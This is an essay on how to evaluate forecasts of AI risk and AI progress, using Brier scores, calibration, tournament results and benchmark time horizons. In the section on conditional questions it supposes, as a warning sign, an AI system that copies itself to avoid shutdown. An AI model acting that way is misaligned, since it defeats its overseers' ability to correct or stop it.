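Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

To calculate calibration error and discrimination, we group forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and r, the frequency across all events. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

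Suppose three people forecast rain for 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Days with rain | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% every day | 20 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Ben | 10% on 80 days, 60% on the other 20 | 8 of 80, 12 of 20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.120 |
| Carla | 0% on Ben's 80 days, 90% on his other 20 | 8 of 80, 12 of 20 | 0.026 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.146 |

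Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben can help someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Carla distinguishes rainy days from dry ones as well as Ben does but is overconfident. She still scores better than Anna, who can't distinguish them at all.

Someone who learned from thirty calm years that technologies rarely cause disasters could be in Anna's position, right about how often disasters happen but unable to tell which technology will cause one.

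### Why honest answers score best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. If someone believes p and reports q, her expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change the second term, so she does best by reporting q = p. A rule that used the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it would encourage dishonesty, because anyone who thought an event less likely than not would get the best expected score by giving it a probability of zero.

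The incentive to report one's true belief is very weak for rare events, though. Someone who believes 3% but reports 0.38% adds only about 0.0007 to her expected Brier score. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a score of 0.086 for the company's superforecasters on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a betting market. That gap is more than twenty times as large. The penalty is the same for someone who believes 0.38% but reports 3%, so a forecaster could overstate such a risk eightfold with little effect on her score.

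Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. It gives more weight to rare events, because someone who gave 0.01% to an event that then happens receives twice the penalty of someone who gave 1%. But it too can be calculated only once the outcomes are known.

### What reaching 2100 would prove

Suppose 0.38% and 3% are the only two candidates for the true risk, and humanity reaches 2100 without going extinct. The lower estimate gave this outcome a probability of 0.9962 and the higher one gave it 0.97, so the evidence favors the lower estimate by

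0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03 to 1.

Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would now give the lower one a probability of 50.7%. Favoring it by 20 to 1 would require about 113 independent safe outcomes of the same kind, since 1.027^113 is about 20. Each outcome would have to be something like a separate planet getting through a century with AI, so 113 safe years on Earth would not count as 113 outcomes.

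A single catastrophe would favor the higher estimate by 3 / 0.38, or about 8 to 1, enough to offset about 78 safe outcomes, but nobody could score the estimates if that catastrophe were extinction.

Estimates for smaller disasters are easier to tell apart. The XPT reports estimates of 2.13% and 12% for the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. We would still need about 29 independent safe outcomes to favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

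Asking more people doesn't help, because the same outcome settles all of their forecasts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament noticed that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was only twice the lower end. That interval shows how precisely the sample estimates superforecasters' typical opinion, not how likely that opinion is to be right.

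### Accuracy on questions that resolve soon

The usual substitute is to score people on questions that resolve within months or a few years, then put more trust in the long-term estimates of those who do well. Accuracy on such questions is partly a skill. A researcher writing in Scientific American described about half a million predictions on almost 300 geopolitical questions, and found that some forecasters were better than others. A record of about twenty questions was enough to make use of the difference.

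Large groups can also be very well calibrated. The largest study of this, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (PNAS, 2026; preprint title *The knowability of the future*), examined about one million resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. The forecasts covered twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, as Tabarrok summarizes the result in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

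NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language account of the study, adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of the time a question was open, when much of the information was still missing. They became more accurate later mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. As in the rain example, the crowds began somewhat like Anna and became more like Ben. This is encouraging for long-term forecasting because it suggests that people can give sensible probabilities while they still know little.

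A well-calibrated group average doesn't show that any one person is well calibrated. If one forecaster's answers are always ten percentage points too high and another's are always ten points too low, their average can be perfectly calibrated. The study's longest questions also covered only a period of years, while a forecast about 2100 covers three-quarters of a century.

Calibration varies with the subject, too. According to NEWSru.co.il, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration depended on the subject and on how far off the event was. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI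 progress every year, so the tendency to overestimate technology events may not apply to AI. If it does, AI risk estimates might be too high.

This substitute is weakest for rare events. *Is The Wisdom of Crowds Prone to Exaggeration?*, an analysis of forecasts on Metaculus, found that large groups tend to overestimate the probability of unlikely events. If events forecast at 3% happen only 1% of the time, the forecasts are three times too high, but they look almost perfect on a calibration chart that runs from 0% to 100%. This error matters little in election forecasts but could account for much of the disagreement about extinction.

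A better test would use only unlikely events. Suppose the younger researcher picks 300 unrelated events, such as a particular bridge closing or a particular minister resigning within the year, and gives each a 3% chance. About nine should happen if he is well calibrated, but only about one if the things he calls 3% likely really happen 0.38% of the time. A few years of such questions could show whether he exaggerates small risks in general, though not whether he exaggerates the risk from AI.

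The events do need to be unrelated. In Good Judgment's comparison, the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket that Democrats would win in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and they did. Those three races account for about three-quarters of the gap between the two average scores. (The scores assume that the Democrat also won in Alaska, where counting was unfinished.) If Democrats did better than expected everywhere for the same reason, the sixteen races were closer to one test than to sixteen. Questions about AI could have the same problem, because one breakthrough might settle dozens of them at once.

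Old long-term forecasts could show whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT partly to solve this problem. It plans to compare each participant's accuracy on questions that resolved by 2024 with their accuracy on questions for 2030 and 2050. Until those dates arrive, we have to guess how well short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy.

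Good forecasters also disagree about AI. Another commenter on the institute's announcement noted that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd had both done very well in a general forecasting contest, and both gave higher estimates of catastrophic AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this was a tiny and possibly biased sample, but it is a reason not to assume that forecasting skill leads to low estimates.

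### Conditional questions about warning signs

Two people who disagree about the risk by 2100 may also disagree about an event that could happen sooner. Suppose the younger researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that evaluators will find, by 2030, an AI system that copies itself to avoid shutdown, and the chip designer puts the chance at 10%. Finding one would favor his estimate by 6 to 1, and not finding one would favor hers by 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25 to 1. Either result would be much stronger evidence than the 1.03 to 1 we would get from reaching 2100 safely.

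To connect the warning sign to extinction, each of them also has to estimate how likely extinction by 2100 would be if evaluators found such a system. Suppose the chip designer says beforehand that the finding would raise her estimate from 0.5% to 3%. If evaluators then find the system and she still says 0.5%, she should be able to explain what else she has learned. If she has no good explanation, we have reason to think that evidence affects her estimate less than she believes.

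This method fails if the two people expect the same things in the near future, as the most and least worried XPT participants largely did. If both give a warning sign a 30% chance, they get the same score whether or not it appears. The conditional estimates can't be scored either, because they are still about extinction.

Conditional questions can also mislead us about causes. Alexander explains that if we ask how the economy will do if Democrats win an election, the answer may be "badly" only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks pausing AI research is a good idea might still say that extinction is more likely if AI companies pause in 2030, because she expects them to do so only after something frightening has happened.

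### AI forecasters

AI systems can make thousands of forecasts in the time a person takes to make a few, so their calibration is easier to test. On ordinary questions, they now do about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. For the first time, a system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgment about one-off events. The superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

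Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of these questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered just by looking in a database. It also argues that the best systems may mostly be repeating market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by humans, so it has a stake in the answer, but the second objection is important because a system that copies a well-calibrated market will look well calibrated only on questions that have a market.

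Other contests have produced results similar to the institute's. In early 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals scored 1.25 points more per question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. A year earlier, they had led by about 20 points. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, but by August 2026 he thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

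According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and were working on a better measure. For questions about causes, the institute is using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see how the result differs. This gives them a correct answer to check forecasts against, which they could never get for the real world.

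Nobody has shown that AI systems make well-calibrated forecasts over several decades, either. Although they have had no careers themselves, they learned from the writing of people who have, so they may not be neutral judges of AI risk. If veterans tend to understate the risk, or worried newcomers to overstate it, an AI system could learn the same mistake.

### The same risk in different words

A person's estimate should be the same whether she gives it as a percentage or as odds, because 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same probability. If her two answers differ, at least one is wrong, and we can find that out without waiting until 2100.

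The XPT organizers' public survey of college graduates found the nearly millionfold effect mentioned earlier, roughly the difference between 2% and 1 in 50 million.

One possible reason is that people answering in percentages think of numbers between 1 and 99, as they would for an election, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another is that people answering in odds had seen examples of very unlikely events. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed separating the two explanations by showing some people examples of rare events in percentages, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and others examples of common events in odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

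Experts may be much less sensitive to the format, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the eightfold gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. The simplest check would be to ask each expert for the same estimate in both formats, several weeks apart.

Passing a consistency test doesn't show that someone's estimates are well calibrated. A person who gives every disaster a 0% chance, however the question is asked, would pass but would be badly wrong if one happened.

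### Predicting other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts. If everyone expects the others to be well informed and to answer honestly, the best way to predict their answers is to estimate the risk as carefully as possible. It may also encourage honesty, because someone who is embarrassed to admit an alarming view can express it as a prediction about her colleagues.

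XPT participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI. This is a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who understand other forecasters also tend to understand the world.

But the same pattern could arise if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose five people put a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%, and each predicts that the group's median will match their own answer. The median is 0.5%, so their errors are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 1.5 and 19.5 percentage points. The three people with the lowest estimates predict the median best, and they would do so even if the true risk were 20%.

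Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's estimates, so it can also reward conformity. A forecaster who notices a danger that others have missed loses points if she expects to persuade them and fails. Similar career experience across most of the group would make this worse, because forecasters who shared it would find the others easier to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute treats accuracy at predicting others as a possible early sign of long-term reliability, but it can't test that properly until more of the tournament's questions resolve.

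### A question that meant three things

Some questions are hard to score because people may never agree on what happened. A panel can decide instead, as in the LEAP survey, which asked experts how AI would progress by 2030. The result shows how easily people can misread such questions. The pseudonymous blogger titotal describes the case in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*.

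The experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The report on the survey originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario. The experts had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

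These questions can have quite different answers. In titotal's example, someone thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of wrongly choosing it otherwise. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Suppose instead that 90% and 20% are the shares of members she expects to choose "rapid" in each case. Her best answer to the question LEAP posed is again 36%, because LEAP scored squared errors. If LEAP had scored absolute errors, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

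We can also run the calculation backward. Someone with the same view of the panel who answered 23% to LEAP's question would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 4%. But someone who misread the question might have meant that the chance itself was 23%, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so we can't recover the experts' real beliefs from the average answer.

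The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the idea behind the question. Ezra Karger argued that even if an expert, Bob, will say progress was rapid whatever happens, asking him what his colleagues will say still produces a useful forecast that researchers can score. titotal accepted that scoreable questions are valuable and that an error in one of 18 questions didn't undermine the rest of the report. The suggested remedy was to ask experts how likely rapid progress is and, separately, how they expect the panel to vote.

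A commenter on titotal's post also objected that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. An expert who expected less progress could only choose "slow", and reading about such capable machines might have raised everyone's expectations.

### Ranking the evidence

The following kinds of evidence would help show whether a person's AI risk estimate is well calibrated, from strongest to weakest:

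1. Hundreds of scored forecasts about AI on which the person was well calibrated and beat simple rules such as "nothing will change". They should include many unlikely events and some deadlines at least five years away.
2. Good forecasts of AI warning signs, with conditional estimates written down in advance, and changes of mind afterward that match them.
3. Good calibration on hundreds of unlikely, unrelated events in other fields.
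4. A good Brier score on ordinary short-term questions.
5. The same risk estimate in percentages and in odds, several weeks apart. Failing this test counts heavily against an estimate, but passing it is only weak support.
6. Success at predicting other forecasters' answers, which may only mean that the person thinks as they do.

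## Who has forecast AI progress accurately so far?

Nobody has a consistently good record of forecasting AI progress. In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters badly underestimated progress, and domain experts did so less badly. Most later forecasts that we can check were also too low, although several forecasts of very fast change were wrong too. The more accurate participants in the XPT didn't give noticeably higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than the less accurate ones.

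### Four results that came early

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

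| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The experts did better on every test, but they still gave each of these results less than an even chance.

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

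2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The experts would then have given the whole set of results a probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. A ratio of 65 to 1 would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

But the results weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models drove all of them. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would soon win gold at the olympiad would also have expected high scores on MATH. In the extreme case, where the olympiad result guarantees the other three, each group's probability for the whole set is its probability for the olympiad. The ratio is then 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7 to 1. The four results favor the experts, but perhaps not much more than a single result would.

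*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters were still guessing too low. The researchers may have corrected themselves faster because they worked with the systems or knew more about what was coming.

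### Accuracy across all subjects

The experts' advantage disappeared when the Forecasting Research Institute scored all the resolved questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

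Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tons and experts 600,000.

The experts in both AI and climate forecast more technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. One possible reason is that people choose to study a technology because they expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts are weaker evidence of insight than they seem.

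Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to give weak evidence of beating the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The trend rule's success matters for the claim about careers because people can learn different habits from incremental change. The chip designer from the earlier example might have learned to extend trends. In 2022, she would then have extended a doubling every two years and expected nearly three times as many transistors on a chip by mid-2025. This habit would have served her well on the XPT questions. But she might instead have learned that the world rarely changes much, which would have led her to expect little from any new technology and so to underestimate AI.

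The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Good scores on those questions are weak evidence that a forecaster can recognize when a quantity is changing fast. The scores also don't show whether anyone learned either habit at work.

### Does accuracy go with higher or lower risk estimates?

If accurate forecasters consistently gave low risk estimates, we would have a reason to trust low estimates. To check whether they did, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of several risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

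This makes a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates unlikely. By the earlier sample-size formula, a study of 169 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.21. If accuracy had explained a quarter of the variation in risk estimates (a correlation of 0.5), the institute would almost certainly have detected it.

The study could easily have missed a weaker link. It had only 38 questions, some of them closely related, so luck must have affected people's scores, and this noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The range of skill was also narrow. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the study compared people who were already much better than average. It can't show whether poor forecasters tend to be more or less worried than good ones.

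Combining accuracy scores across subjects may hide a link between accuracy and concern about risk that is specific to AI. Superforecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than experts and were also less accurate on the four AI tests, so a score based only on those tests would probably favor the more worried participants. But the surprising results on those tests shared a cause, so they provide too little independent evidence to rank people.

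The test results also provide evidence only about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed about extinction when told to assume AGI by 2070, and the results don't show which group is right about that.

One question due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91) if he doesn't.

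### A famous problem, solved early

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected that AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in September 2026.

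This was a large error, but one early arrival doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year until it came, an even chance within 27 years implies a chance within three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%.

Well-calibrated people see some of their 7% events happen.

The LEAP panel considered a similar question in August and September 2025, about a year before the solution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

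Many of those with low forecasts appealed to history, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions came at random at that rate, the chance of another within five years would be

1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%,

which is close to the panel's median for 2030. The panelists may not have calculated it this way, but the example shows why the past rate was a poor guide. It came from years in which people did nearly all the work.

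People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year to a year and a half. He was almost right about the timing, although a rival company published the solution. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems. People who trusted Hassabis did better here than people who trusted the president, even though Hassabis had an obvious interest in promoting his company.

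The official scores may not reward them, however. LEAP counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which can't happen until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of this rule. A solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so his 2% will score better than the median expert's 10%, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. The institute took over seven years to award its only earlier prize. A similar delay would also make the answer for 2030 "no", and Mayland's 40% would then score worse than the panel's 20%.

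Mayland expects AI to progress quickly in some fields and slowly in others. His forecast for mathematics by 2030 was twice the panel's, but he expected self-driving cars to provide only 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He thought regulators and manufacturing would slow their rollout. A person's general attitude to technological change may therefore predict their forecasts poorly.

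Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a longer wait. Their median answer to *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035 for an AI solving one of these problems by itself, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. The question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and only 17 people had answered it.

### Forecasts for 2025

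Some groups have done well over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
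| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of about 10 points. Predicting no change would have missed by about 40 points, or about 30 if the starting point were the higher scores of OpenAI's o3, a model announced around the time the survey opened. Across the XPT's subjects, by contrast, predicting no change was hard to beat.

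The respondents also knew roughly how uncertain they were. When they gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, it did so 77% of the time on average, varying from 58% for revenue to 87% for the question they did best on.

These forecasters had nearly the opposite background and views from the chip designer. Among the 73% with professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The survey had no group of veterans for comparison, so the forecasters' good results don't show that newcomers forecast AI better than veterans. Most respondents also came from the audience of the AI Digest, a publication about AI, so they probably followed the subject closely.

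Within the survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the tests than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The XPT also found little relationship between near-term accuracy and beliefs about the longer run.

Even these worried forecasters underestimated one danger. OpenAI had rated as medium the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that it would raise this rating to high, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

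When o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%, forecasts went from about 30% too low to about 10% too high. The review's author also forecast too high, expecting a score well above 50% by the end of 2025, and later blamed this partly on reading too much into o3.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a human expert needs for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which an AI is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

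When LEAP asked about this measure on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted.

The experts' forecast was close to what the long-run trend implied. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, METR's time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from April 20, it would reach

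1.5 × 2^(255/210) ≈ 3.5 hours

by December 31. AI covered most of that distance in under three weeks. If growth then continued at the same historical rate from 3 hours and 6 minutes, the horizon would be nearly 7 hours by the end of 2026. At the faster rate that Greenblatt reported for 2025, a doubling every 135 days, it would be about 10.5 hours.

The panel's forecast was almost certainly too low, though this conclusion rests on extrapolations. The forecast would be right only if the record had risen by less than a tenth after May. But in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described abilities relevant to AI research as still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

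Superforecasters thought the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

The panel had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three.

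People who follow AI closely have underestimated it too. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The existing trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, and that she now expected more than 100 by December. METR had too few long tasks to measure the model precisely, so its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

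We should be careful about scoring forecasts on this scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend from the easier range could overestimate later progress.

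The tasks also don't cover everything that matters. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. A forecaster who expected slow progress on this kind of work may have been right about it but badly wrong about coding.

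### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly expanding training by trial and error. The leading model that month, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat faster than before but had not included any very large jumps.

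*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes far more capable than people, also predicted faster progress than occurred. One of its models assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that this model put the 80% horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached only 25 minutes that August. The record was still only 1.5 hours when LEAP asked about it in April 2026. Another commenter noted that the scenario forecast a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%. The best score had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year.

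The gap may be larger for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's tasks were more than 100 times as long as those AI was completing at either company. Part of that gap probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with messy office work, but a forecast that AI will soon do research by itself also has to hold for messy work.

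By another measure, *AI 2027* predicted slower progress than has occurred. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts this several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both findings could be correct, since AI can speed up a research team a lot without being able to finish long projects alone. How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far therefore depends on which of its predictions we score.
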